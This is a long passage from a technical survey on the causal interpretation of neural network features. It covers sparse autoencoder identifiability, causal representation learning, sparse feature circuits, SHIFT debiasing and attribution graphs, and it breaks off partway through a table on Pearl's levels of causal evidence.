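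Adding more indicators solves this under certain conditions. With 3 indicators that each have a loading of 0.7, Guttman's bound is 0.48. With 30 it is 0.93, and with 300 it is 0.99. Enough weak indicators also give a high bound, such as 0.95 for 4,096 loadings of 0.1. Peeters proves that the indeterminacy vanishes as the number of indicators grows without limit, provided that the number of latent variables stays finite, each latent variable keeps a fixed share of the indicators, and the nonzero loadings, weighted by the precision of their indicators, don't shrink towards zero. Peeters concludes that the factor model suits data with very many dimensions better than it suits traditional questionnaires.

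A layer with thousands of units doesn't qualify if its features are in superposition, because Peeters assumes fewer than half as many latent variables as indicators, and superposition means more features than units. In the earlier example, three features share two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, ρ² is 2/3 for each, and Guttman's bound is 1/3. In general, the average of ρ² over m uncorrelated features in n units is at most n/m. With four times as many features as units, the average is at most 1/4, and the corresponding bound is −½. Adding units doesn't help if the number of features grows just as fast.

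Sparsity can remove this uncertainty. If only one of the three features is active at a time, the activation (2, 0) can only mean that the first feature has the value 2.

SAE features avoid factor indeterminacy in a more trivial way, because the encoder determines their values exactly, with no random t. The ambiguity is instead in the choice of dictionary, and another SAE with a different dictionary of directions would compute different values from the same activations.

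### Choosing a sparse dictionary

Sparsity often determines the axes as well. Suppose plural and past tense seldom occur together, and an input has z = (3, 0). On the turned axes, the same input is u = (2.12, −2.12), which raises the sum of the absolute feature values from 3 to 4.24. An SAE's sparsity penalty therefore favours the original axes.

Larger dictionaries bring the ambiguity back. Let a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.71, 0.71). Then

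(2, 1) = 2a + b = a + 1.41c.

Both descriptions use two features and reconstruct the activation perfectly, so an SAE that keeps the two largest features has the same loss with either. The usual penalty is lower for the second, whose total is 2.41 instead of 3, but a smaller total is no evidence that the network computed c.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that a dictionary may not determine the feature values. For at least one dictionary, any continuous encoder with k active features can be replaced by a different encoder that reconstructs the activations equally accurately but activates different features for some inputs. Finding the same directions in every training run therefore doesn't guarantee that the features have been recovered uniquely.

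They also prove a positive result. Two SAEs must have nearly the same directions and feature values, apart from order and sign, if four conditions hold:

- Both reconstruct almost every activation with an error of at most ε.
- Features that are active on the same input, or on either of two randomly chosen inputs, have sufficiently distinct directions.
- Features occur in enough different combinations, and no two always occur together.
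- Within each combination, the feature values vary enough.

As ε approaches zero, so does the disagreement between the SAEs. The condition on directions, an *approximate restricted isometry property*, requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z built from those features, where D is the dictionary and δ measures how far it may distort lengths. The dictionary of a, b and c fails. The difference between the two descriptions of (2, 1) is z = (1, 1, −1.41), for which ‖z‖² = 4 but Dz = 0.

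The condition on combinations is doubtful for real text. British spelling and British vocabulary nearly always occur together, so an SAE may merge them into one feature in every training run. Two SAEs can then agree on a feature that no later layer uses. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat agreement between runs as necessary for finding the true features but don't claim it is sufficient.

### Why data alone is not enough

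SAEs assume a linear decoder. Researchers who want to recover the concepts behind a text face a harder problem, because the function g that turns concepts z into text x is unknown and certainly not linear. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independent sources are not identifiable if g can be any nonlinear function. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result for "disentangled" representations, in which each learned variable should correspond to one factor of the data.

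The problem arises even with two independent latent variables. We can stretch each one until it is normally distributed, rotate the axes by 45 degrees, and undo the stretching. Each new variable then mixes both old ones, but the new pair has exactly the same distribution as the old pair because the rotation keeps independent normal variables independent. A decoder that first reverses these steps produces exactly the same data. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

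Researchers can only escape this result by assuming more or by collecting a different kind of data:

| Addition | Why it helps | The difficulty with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Mixtures of features are active more often than the features themselves | Some concepts almost always occur together |
| Varied environments | The links between latent variables change while the mixing function stays the same | News and fiction may also differ in how the network encodes them |
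| Paired inputs | Whatever the two inputs share cancels out | Changing one concept in a text often changes others |
| Interventions | Changing a latent variable reveals what it affects | The variable's location is what researchers want to find |

*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) summarises what interventions can identify. If the mixing function is linear, one "hard" intervention on each latent variable, which cuts it off from its causes, identifies the variables and their graph. A "soft" intervention, which only changes how a variable depends on its causes, leaves each recovered variable mixed with its ancestors in the graph. Some theorems for linear mixing allow each intervention to affect several unknown variables. Nonlinear mixing needs two different hard interventions per variable as well as data without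 interventions. Researchers can set a network's units exactly, but patching an attention head may still be a soft intervention on the features downstream of it.

Labels can help too. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study networks trained to classify inputs x = g(z), where g is invertible but otherwise unknown. They assume that each label's score is a weighted sum of the latent variables, W\*z, and that exponentiating and normalising the scores gives the true probabilities. If the layer has at least as many dimensions as the rank of W\*, any network with the lowest possible loss computes

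h = Az + ν,

where ν has no effect on the output. Training has then undone the nonlinear g, up to a linear mixture.

Sparsity can make it possible to recover the latent variables from their mixture. Suppose the labels depend on z only through a smaller set of measurements A\*z, and at most k latent variables are nonzero at a time. If any 2k columns of A\* are linearly independent, only one z with at most k nonzero entries fits the activations. The three directions in a plane meet this condition for k = 1, because any two of them are independent. They fail for k = 2 because they sum to zero, so activating the first two equally produces the same activations as giving the third a negative value of the same size.

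A unique answer may still be hard to find. In simulations with one active variable at a time, unsupervised dictionary learning recovered the latent variables with an average correlation of only about 0.86, and it did worse when more were active. Zhou and Klindt acknowledge that their assumptions rarely hold exactly in real data. Predicting the next word is a kind of classification, but a weighted sum is a poor model of negation, which reverses the effect of a word like "good". The theorem also covers only the layer from which the network reads its output. A companion theorem shows that if the rank of the score matrix W\* exceeds that layer's dimension, the best encoding is generally nonlinear, which undermines the case for a linear dictionary.

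### Do two training runs find the same features?

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in 2025 by training SAEs on the same model and data with different random seeds. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest features, were less stable across seeds than SAEs with the usual sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

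Nelson and colleagues measured both directions and feature values. They trained SAEs with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time, on a 768-dimensional layer of Pythia-160M. Besides the standard TopK version, they tried one that allows negative feature values. Their "identifiable SAE" (iSAE) adds a penalty that favours distinct directions, and another version also replaces the single-step encoder with a five-step one. They paired up the features of different runs by the similarity of their directions:

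| Version | Similarity of paired directions (cosine) | Overlap of active features | Relative difference in values | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 | 0.166 |
| TopK with negative values | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 | 0.179 |
| iSAE, five-step encoder | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 | 0.148 |

The overlap is the number of features active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. An overlap of 0.398 means roughly 23 of the 40 active features have an active partner in the other SAE. The directions look fairly stable by comparison, so comparing only directions would have missed much of the disagreement.

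Allowing negative values accounts for most of the improvement. The extra penalty made the SAEs less stable on Pythia, but it helped on DINOv2, an image model, raising the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but also the least stable directions. These results are consistent with the theorem because the SAEs don't meet its conditions. Nelson and colleagues scaled every activation to length 1, so an average error of 0.15 is far from zero. They suspect that training fails to find the best solution.

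The results were much better on their artificial data. With directions drawn independently at random, the five-step version had an overlap of 0.997 and the standard TopK SAE only 0.113. However, the true feature values in these data were often negative, and a TopK SAE can represent a negative value only by using a second feature for the opposite direction, so the comparison was bound to favour the signed versions. On a test of how well the features of Pythia SAEs identify known concepts, iSAE and TopK scored almost the same, at 0.907 and 0.909.

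### When do two features count as the same?

A figure like 30% depends on the rule for matching features. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish several kinds of similarity. One can compare the features' directions, the inputs on which they are active, or the changes in the model's output when somebody removes them. For features with activations z_j and z_k, the similarity of activation patterns is

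E[z_j z_k] / √(E[z_j²] E[z_k²]),

where E is the average over inputs.

The similarity of two features' directions can differ completely from the similarity of their activation patterns. Two features might have the same direction even though one is active only in news and the other only in fiction, so their directional similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. Units for British spelling and British vocabulary are nearly the reverse, with perpendicular directions and almost identical activation patterns.

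If the rest of the network is linear, the similarity of two features' effects (their causal similarity) is their activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between their directions after the later layers have transformed them. Perpendicular features can therefore have the same effect on the output. The news and fiction features have a causal similarity of zero because they are never active on the same input, even though adding either one to an activation would have the same effect.

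Splitting makes matching harder still. If one SAE has a feature for parents and another SAE divides it into two equally strong features that are never active together, each half has an activation similarity of √½, or about 0.71, with the whole. Both halves would count as matches at a threshold of 0.7, but neither would at 0.8.

Suvorikova and colleagues therefore let one feature partly match several others, and weight each feature by its average squared activation. In a tiny language model trained on children's stories, a feature from one SAE and a feature from another both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". Their method assigned 98.75% of the first feature to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second, a difference that a yes-or-no match would not show.

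They then compared SAEs trained with different seeds, at two sizes, in three larger models, including GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The strongest features, with half of the total weight, accounted for 16–29% of the disagreement between SAEs, while the weakest, with a tenth of the weight, accounted for 28–40%. Strong features are a safer basis for causal claims than weak ones, at least for repeatability. These comparisons used activation patterns, so they don't show whether the matched features have the same effects on the output.

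### Recovering concepts from language models

Some researchers have tried to give language model features the guarantees of causal representation learning. Shruti Joshi and colleagues proposed *sparse shift autoencoders* in 2025, which use paired texts. If each text's activations are a linear mixture of its concepts, the difference between two texts is

h′ − h = W(z′ − z).

Everything the texts have in common cancels out. The autoencoder then looks for a sparse description of the difference, so it only has to assume that few concepts change between the texts, not that few are present. Joshi and colleagues proved that this identifies the concepts even if several unknown ones change at once, provided the pairs vary enough. In tests on Llama-3.1, they steered single concepts accurately.

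Sparse changes are more plausible than sparse texts, since even a short sentence has a tense, a topic, a tone and a grammatical structure. But the pairs still need enough variety. If every formal version of a text is also longer, the method can't separate formality from length. The equation also requires a concept to shift the activations in the same direction whatever the rest of the text contains, but attention and the nonlinear layers don't guarantee this.

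Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, start from a model in which discrete concepts generate both a text x and its next word. They prove that the representation from which the language model predicts that word is approximately

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(zᵢ | x)] + b,

where the bracket lists the log probability of every value of every concept, given the text. The theorem has three conditions. The words' output vectors must be diverse enough, the text must almost determine the concepts, and the distribution of concepts must differ little from one next word to another.

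Their method, ConCA, is designed to undo the mixture A. It resembles an SAE but applies the sparsity penalty to the exponentials of the features. A log probability of zero means that a concept is certainly present, so pushing the features themselves towards zero would favour marking concepts as present.

Liu and colleagues tested ConCA on 27 sets of counterfactual text pairs, with the texts in each pair differing in one concept. The features from ConCA's best version correlated with supervised estimates of the concepts at about 0.70–0.80, compared with 0.60–0.70 for SAEs. The comparison somewhat favours ConCA, because the supervised estimates come from the same theory and the correlations were also used to choose ConCA's settings. Across 113 datasets, ConCA often did better than SAEs at classification with few training examples, but the differences were not statistically significant. It also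 did better on nearly all of the eight tests with unfamiliar kinds of data.

Sarcasm is again a problem for the condition that texts almost determine their concepts. If texts determined every concept exactly, each probability would be 0 or 1, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, which no activation can represent. The formula can therefore hold only approximately, when texts determine their concepts closely but not exactly. It also doesn't make the concepts unique. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many mixtures could produce the same representation, and that several sparse solutions may fit equally well in practice.

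Chen and colleagues go further and infer a causal graph among the concepts. Their method, CREATOR, assumes a linear SEM whose latent variables y produce the activations through a fixed linear map, x = Hy. The disturbances must be independent, and at most one may be normally distributed. The researcher must know the number of latent variables and have at least that many environments, and the strengths of the causal links must vary sufficiently between environments. Under these assumptions CREATOR recovers the graph, but it may leave a variable mixed with some of its causes.

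For their case study, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 and DeepSeek write 900 stories in each of three styles: news, fairy tales and plain text. Each story had a background, a condition and an ending, which served as the three latent variables. The researchers ran the stories through six other language models, took the last hidden states and used random projections to reduce them to 30 numbers per story. They used common sense to decide the correct graph, in which the background affects the condition and both affect the ending. CREATOR found 15 of the 18 arrows across the six models, compared with 8 for an earlier method, and got the whole graph right for three models.

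This score can't detect false arrows between unconnected variables, because the supposedly correct graph connects every pair. A method that always drew all three arrows in that order would score 18 out of 18. Even a perfect result would leave the "ending" variable mixed with the background and the condition, because both are causes that the theorem allows CREATOR to leave mixed in.

The assumptions are also far from plausible for real activations. If x = Hy held with three latent variables, the 30 numbers for each story would lie in a three-dimensional space, and three values would capture everything the model encoded about the story. A single number can hardly describe a story's background. Chen and colleagues present the study only as a proof of concept. GPT-4 and DeepSeek wrote the stories and the six models only read them, so an arrow from background to ending would describe how GPT-4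 and DeepSeek write, even if CREATOR had recovered it perfectly.

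## What do methods that combine learned features with interventions show?

Recorded activations can't show whether a learned feature affects the output, so some researchers learn the features first and then change them inside the network. This gives direct evidence about what the features do, though it doesn't make them unique.

### An early attempt on image classifiers

In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) built causal models of networks that classify images. They thought a causal model of individual neurons would be correct but would explain little. People want to know whether a head in the picture made the network detect a pedestrian, and usually no single neuron represents the head.

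They also argued that a network's own activations have no special status. Suppose somebody inserts two linear layers whose weight matrices W₁ and W₂ are inverses of each other:

W₂(W₁h) = h.

The later layers receive the same h as before, so the output doesn't change. But the activations between the new layers, W₁h, can be almost any linear mixture of the old ones, so we can't tell from the output which coordinates are meaningful. Harradon and colleagues chose the ones that people would find easiest to interpret.

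They trained autoencoders at several depths of each network. If a is a layer's activation vector, â its reconstruction and r the rest of the network, training minimised a weighted sum of three losses:

- The *shallow* loss, |a − â|₁, is the total absolute reconstruction error.
- The *deep* loss, KL(r(a) ‖ r(â)), measures how much the reconstruction changes the network's class probabilities.
- The *interpretability* loss favours features that are sparse, independent and smooth across the image.

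The deep loss had much more weight than the shallow one. An SAE trained only on reconstruction can drop a small part of the activations that a later unit depends on, and the deep loss penalises that omission. The researchers inspected the features and adjusted the loss weights until the results looked reasonable, so the choice of features partly reflects their judgement.

Each feature had a map showing where in the image it was active. The researchers ran the network on many images and set each map to zero with a probability of 0.1. They then averaged each map, sorted the averages into two bins and fitted a Bayesian network, a causal graph with a probability table for each variable given its parents. They set the arrows by the order of the layers, making every feature depend on all the features one level earlier.

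Their measure of causal effect compares an intervention with no intervention:

Effect(xᵢ → xⱼ) = P(xⱼ | do(xᵢ), Z) − P(xⱼ | Z).

Here Z is whatever is known about variables that xᵢ doesn't affect. The *expected causal effect* averages this over the possible values of xᵢ, weighted by their probability given everything observed. Suppose a feature for heads is on in half of all images. The network detects a person 90% of the time if somebody turns the feature on and 50% of the time if they turn it off, which makes 70% overall if nothing else affects both the feature and the detection. For an image in which the feature is on, the effect is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, whereas comparing "on" with "off" would give 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

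In a pedestrian detector, the strongest feature had an expected effect of 0.175. A feature for a person's outline had an effect of 0.097, and one for feet only 0.0007, which suggests that the detector hardly relies on feet. However, these numbers come from the fitted Bayesian network, and Harradon and colleagues don't report how well it predicts new interventions. Averaging the maps also discards the positions of the features. An early feature could affect the output through those positions, but the graph has no arrow for that effect.

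### Learning features from contributions

The deep loss makes an autoencoder preserve whatever affects the output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training SAEs on each unit's contribution to the output instead of its activation. The simplest measure of unit j's contribution is its activation times the gradient, hⱼ × ∂y/∂hⱼ.

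In a network that computes Y = 2A, where the two features A and B always agree, the activations are (1, 1) when both features are 1, but the contributions are (2, 0). The contributions therefore distinguish A from B, which the activations can't do.

CODEC computes contributions with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points on a path so that the contributions add up to the output. In ResNet-50, an image classifier whose layers consist of channels, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) found groups of channels that tended to contribute together across 50,000 images. These groups corresponded more closely to image classes than groups learned from activations did, especially in the middle layers.

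The researchers then removed 2% of the channels in a layer, chosen from the two groups most correlated with the class "black widow". This greatly reduced accuracy on black widows but had little effect on other classes. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could accurately recognise only that class. Across classes, choosing channels by their contributions worked better than choosing them by their activations.

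This is good evidence that the selected channels matter. Melander and colleagues call contributions a direct causal measure, but a contribution can differ from the effect of removing a unit. Suppose Y = h₁h₂ and both units rise from 0 to 1 along the path. Integrated gradients give each unit a contribution of ½, although removing either one lowers Y from 1 to 0.

### Sparse feature circuits

To explain how features affect each other, researchers need a graph as well as a list. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, build one for language models as follows:

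1. Use SAEs to split the activations at many places in the model into features and a reconstruction error. The output doesn't change, but every feature and every error is now a node in the computation.
2. Choose pairs of inputs and a measure m of the behaviour. For "The teacher" and "The teachers", m could be log P("are") − log P("is").
3. Estimate how much m would change on the first input if one node took its value from the second.
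4. Average the estimates over many pairs and keep the nodes whose effects exceed a threshold.
5. Estimate the effect that passes along each edge, and keep the edges above a second threshold.

The quantity in step 3 is the node's *indirect effect*:

IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean).

Measuring this directly would take a separate run for every node, so the researchers approximate it with a gradient:

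IE ≈ (∂m/∂a)(a_patch − a_clean).

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all nodes at once. It can fail if the slope changes between the two values. If m = max(0, a − 1) and a goes from 0 to 3, the true effect is 2, but the estimate is zero because the slope at 0 is zero. Averaging the slope over ten points, as Marks and colleagues do, gives an estimate of 2.1. They found that the single-slope estimate was usually accurate but too small in the earliest layers.

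For an edge from node u to node d, the estimate is

(∂m/∂d)(∂d/∂u)(u_patch − u_clean).

The effect along the edge from u to d is 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3 if u changes by 3, d changes by 0.5 per unit of u, and m changes by 2 per unit of d. If u also affects d through intermediate nodes, the method subtracts the effects through those nodes to avoid counting them twice.

Marks and colleagues report that errors in the SAEs for Pythia-70M made up 1–15% of the activation variance. Keeping these errors as nodes shows where the features don't explain part of the behaviour. But an error node is a whole vector that nobody can label, and it may combine many concepts.

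### How faithful are the circuits?

To test a circuit C, the researchers set every node outside it to its average value and measure m again. Circuit faithfulness is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 for the empty circuit and 3 for C, the faithfulness is ½. For completeness, they remove the circuit instead and calculate the faithfulness of what remains, which should be close to zero.

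Marks and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement, as in "The girls that the teacher sees have". About 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma-2-2B, a larger open model from Google. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia-70M and about 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B to account for half the performance. Removing a few of the feature nodes eliminated the models' ability to do the task, even with all SAE errors left in place.

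The circuits that the researchers labelled by hand explain much less. They have 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, both with a faithfulness of 0.21. They show two routes to the right verb. In one, features that detect a singular or plural subject promote matching verbs directly. In the other, features that detect the end of the relative clause help carry information about the subject across the clause. This is a plausible account of how the models handle such sentences, but measured by faithfulness, it covers only about a fifth of their performance.

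The larger circuits have limitations too. The researchers left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation because early features respond to particular words that may not appear in the test sentences. Faithfulness also dropped sharply without the residual stream's error nodes, so part of the score depends on vectors that nobody can interpret. Retraining the SAEs could also produce partly different nodes.

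The faithfulness test also provides little evidence about the edges. The test keeps all the connections between the selected nodes, including those the circuit leaves out, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can hide how incomplete a circuit is. Different methods can also find circuits that score well. In GPT-2 small, the regression-based circuits of Yin and colleagues scored about as well as intervention-based ones.

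Marks and colleagues also automated the method and produced circuits for thousands of behaviours in Pythia-70M. Some behaviours that looked uniform had several mechanisms. For example, the model continues a numbered list using both general counting features and features that respond to specific patterns, such as an "A" that was followed by a 3 earlier in the text. They describe evaluating these circuits as an open problem.

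### Removing gender from a profession classifier

An incomplete circuit can still be useful for changing a model. Marks and colleagues tested this on Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. They trained a linear classifier on a language model's activations to distinguish professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession always agreed, like features A and B, so the classifier couldn't learn from the labels which one to use. The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

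In their method, SHIFT, the researchers find the classifier's feature circuit, read examples of text that activate each feature, and set the features they judge irrelevant to zero inside the model. They can then retrain the classifier on the original biased data. They removed 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia-70M circuit and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma-2-2B circuit. For example, they removed a feature that responded to words about women in women's biographies and kept one for nursing terms.

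For Pythia, this raised accuracy on professions from 61.9% to 88.5%, and retraining raised it to 93.1%. The share of the classifier's answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Removing the same number of random features changed almost nothing. Removing 55 neurons, chosen with the help of the balanced data, raised profession accuracy to only 75.5%.

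In 2026 Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with CircuitLasso, their regression method, and added the larger Gemma-2-9B. Each cell below gives the results for Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order and in per cent:

| Method | Accuracy on professions | Agreement with gender | Accuracy for the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 / 69.6 / 70.8 | 87.4 / 79.5 / 78.2 | 24.4 / 4.1 / 23.4 |
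| SHIFT | 88.5 / 72.8 / 77.1 | 54.0 / 51.6 / 52.8 | 76.0 / 43.7 / 67.9 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 / 77.5 / 81.5 | 50.1 / 50.7 / 50.3 | 75.8 / 50.5 / 69.8 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 / 94.2 / 96.0 | 52.0 / 52.4 / 51.3 | 89.0 / 92.4 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2 / 95.1 / 96.9 | 50.6 / 52.8 / 50.5 | 88.7 / 92.9 / 91.5 |
| Keyword similarity | 83.3 / 90.1 / 94.7 | 60.1 / 50.2 / 50.0 | 67.7 / 86.8 / 91.5 |
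| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 / 95.1 / 95.7 | 49.4 / 50.2 / 50.0 | 91.4 / 91.7 / 90.5 |

SHIFT and CircuitLasso are about equally accurate after retraining. For Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues report somewhat better results for SHIFT, with 76.0% on professions before retraining and 95.0% after, which makes the difference even smaller. CircuitLasso needed roughly an eighth of the computing time, not counting the time people spent reading features, but it also required less computation because it considered features in only one layer.

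SHIFT and CircuitLasso intervene on different systems. SHIFT removes features inside the language model, which then runs the rest of its computation with the changed activations. CircuitLasso fits a sparse linear classifier directly to SAE features, such as those from layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, and sets some of that classifier's inputs to zero. If the classifier's score is 2f₁ + f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the values of two features, removing the first lowers the score by exactly 2f₁. The regression weight therefore correctly measures the feature's causal effect on the new classifier, but it doesn't show how Gemma uses the feature.

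Neither method identified gender as the wrong signal from the biased data. People supplied that information by reading the features. The keyword method in the table didn't need a circuit. It classifies each biography by how similar its activations are to those for words like "hospital" and "university", and it did almost as well as the others on Gemma-2-9B.

Equal accuracy therefore shows that regression can find features worth removing using little compute. It doesn't show that the two methods found the same features, or that either method found the right connections between features. SHIFT's comparison with random features is causal evidence that the chosen features together affected the classifier through the language model.

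### Attribution graphs

Sparse feature circuits keep the language model's own computation and add SAE features to it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, instead replace part of the model. They train a *cross-layer transcoder*, which predicts the outputs of the model's MLPs from sparse features:

a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l)

ŷ_l = Σ_{k≤l} D_{k→l} a_k

Here x_l is the residual stream at layer l, a_l contains the feature values, and ŷ_l approximates the output of that layer's MLP. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Each feature can contribute to the approximated MLP outputs at its own layer and every later one, whereas an SAE reconstructs the same activations it reads.

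Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases. The sample included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy predictions.

To study one prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model. They add whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct at each layer and position, and fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The local model gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The construction guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

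An *attribution graph* shows how the local model reaches its answer. Its nodes are features, input tokens, reconstruction errors and possible outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t has the strength

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t},

where w_{s→t} adds up all the linear routes from s to t. The edges into a feature sum to its value before the threshold. For example, if two features contribute 3 and −1 and an error node contributes 0.4, the sum is 2.4.

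These edges are exact linear effects within the local model. But in the original model, changing one feature might also change the errors and the attention patterns, which the local model holds fixed. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can't explain what causes the errors.

A full graph can have millions of edges. The researchers usually remove about nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. They also group similar features by hand. Lindsey and colleagues used the method in a companion paper to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic.

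### Testing the graphs on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by changing features in the original model. In the graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one route computes the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself in the last column. The size estimate stayed mostly intact, as expected from the graph. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning (6 + 6) would suggest 92.

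In another test, the model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Suppressing either the Jordan features or the sport features strongly affected the answer but had less effect on the other group. This supports the graph, in which the two groups act along separate routes. Across prompts, the researchers found that the results generally matched their graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

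The tests favoured the graphs in some respects. The researchers usually reversed a feature's value instead of setting it to zero, and chose the range of layers that had the largest effect on the output. They also kept the attention patterns fixed, so the results don't cover effects that act by changing attention.

A toy example shows what the tests could miss. Suppose the first MLP copies x, and the second copies the first MLP's output:

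y₁ = x, y₂ = y₁.

In recordings, x and y₁ always agree, so a single cross-layer feature can read x and write both outputs. The graph would then omit the arrow from y₁ to y₂. The researchers' main type of intervention sets the feature's contribution at every layer in a chosen range and prevents the MLPs in that range from responding to each other. If the range includes both MLPs, the intervention changes y₁ and y₂ directly, so it can't show that y₂ depends on y₁. Changing only y₁ and letting the second MLP run would reveal the missing arrow.

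Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original and that their graphs are missing attention circuits. The graphs show what information moves between positions, but not why the model moves it. For example, the word "National" has little influence in their graph for completing the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", possibly because it acts mainly through attention.

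A graph for one prompt also doesn't show how features interact in general. The researchers tried to find these general interactions from the transcoder's weights, but features that are never active together can have large weights between them. Weighting each connection by how often its features are active together gave more sensible results, though it also gave prominence to some connections with extremely small weights.

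### What has 2026 added?

Researchers from several companies and organisations have reproduced and extended attribution graphs and shared results on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Much of the newer work reduces the computing resources the method needs or tries it on other models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, trained a transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight graphics processors. On this model and GPT-2, its graphs had a replacement score of about 0.8, meaning that about 80% of the influence on the output, weighted by strength, passed through features rather than error nodes.

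*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats the replacement score, despite its name, as a measure of reconstruction, or how well a transcoder imitates the MLPs' outputs. It reserves "replacement" for how closely the whole substituted model matches the original's predictions. The paper also argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, learned features may improve on ordinary neurons less than researchers had assumed.

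Full replacement is harder because each layer's errors change what the next layer receives. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image model stayed close to its original performance when transcoders replaced only late layers, but performance fell when they replaced all layers at every position. Simpler transcoders that write to only one layer preserved performance about equally well. *DifFRACT* (2026) extended circuit tracing to an image generator and applied the stricter test, replacing all 32 MLPs without adding error terms.

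Some models are much easier to imitate on particular tasks. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compared language models of four sizes and found that the replacement for the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. This isn't comparable with the earlier 50%, which came from a different model and a sample that excluded easy tokens. The paper concludes that poor transcoders can't explain why it found no circuit for extracting information in the smallest model. This conclusion is too strong, because a replacement can produce the same token as the original by a different mechanism. Ruling out a different mechanism would require changing features in both the original and the replacement and comparing the results.

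### Assumptions, fits and tests

The methods differ in how much of the final explanation comes from experiments on the original network:

| Method | What researchers assume | What they fit | What they test on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harradon and colleagues | Features depend only on those one level earlier | Autoencoders and probability tables | They remove features at random to collect data, but report no separate test of the fitted graph |
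| CODEC | Gradients along a path measure a unit's role | An SAE on contributions | Removing or keeping groups of channels |
| Sparse feature circuits | SAE features are suitable variables, and gradients approximate their effects | SAEs | Removing groups of nodes, but not single edges |
| SHIFT | People can recognise irrelevant features | SAEs and a linear classifier | Removing the chosen features inside the language model |
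| CircuitLasso on Bias in Bios | People can recognise irrelevant features, and a linear score is adequate | SAEs and a sparse linear classifier | Nothing inside the language model |
| Attribution graphs | Attention patterns and errors stay fixed | A cross-layer transcoder | Changing groups of features on selected prompts, with attention fixed |

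## What evidence does each kind of causal claim need?

When researchers remove a group of features and the output changes, they know that the group matters. They need different evidence for each of these further causal claims: that every feature in the group matters, that another group could have the same effect, and that the result holds for other prompts.

### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Association* questions ask which variables vary together in recorded data. *Intervention* questions ask what happens, usually on average, when somebody changes a variable. *Counterfactual* questions ask what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level generally can't answer questions at a higher one.

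Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate the levels with a language model that refuses harmful requests:

| Level | Question | What the answer supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do a layer's activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer represents or computes refusal |
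| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new kinds of prompt |
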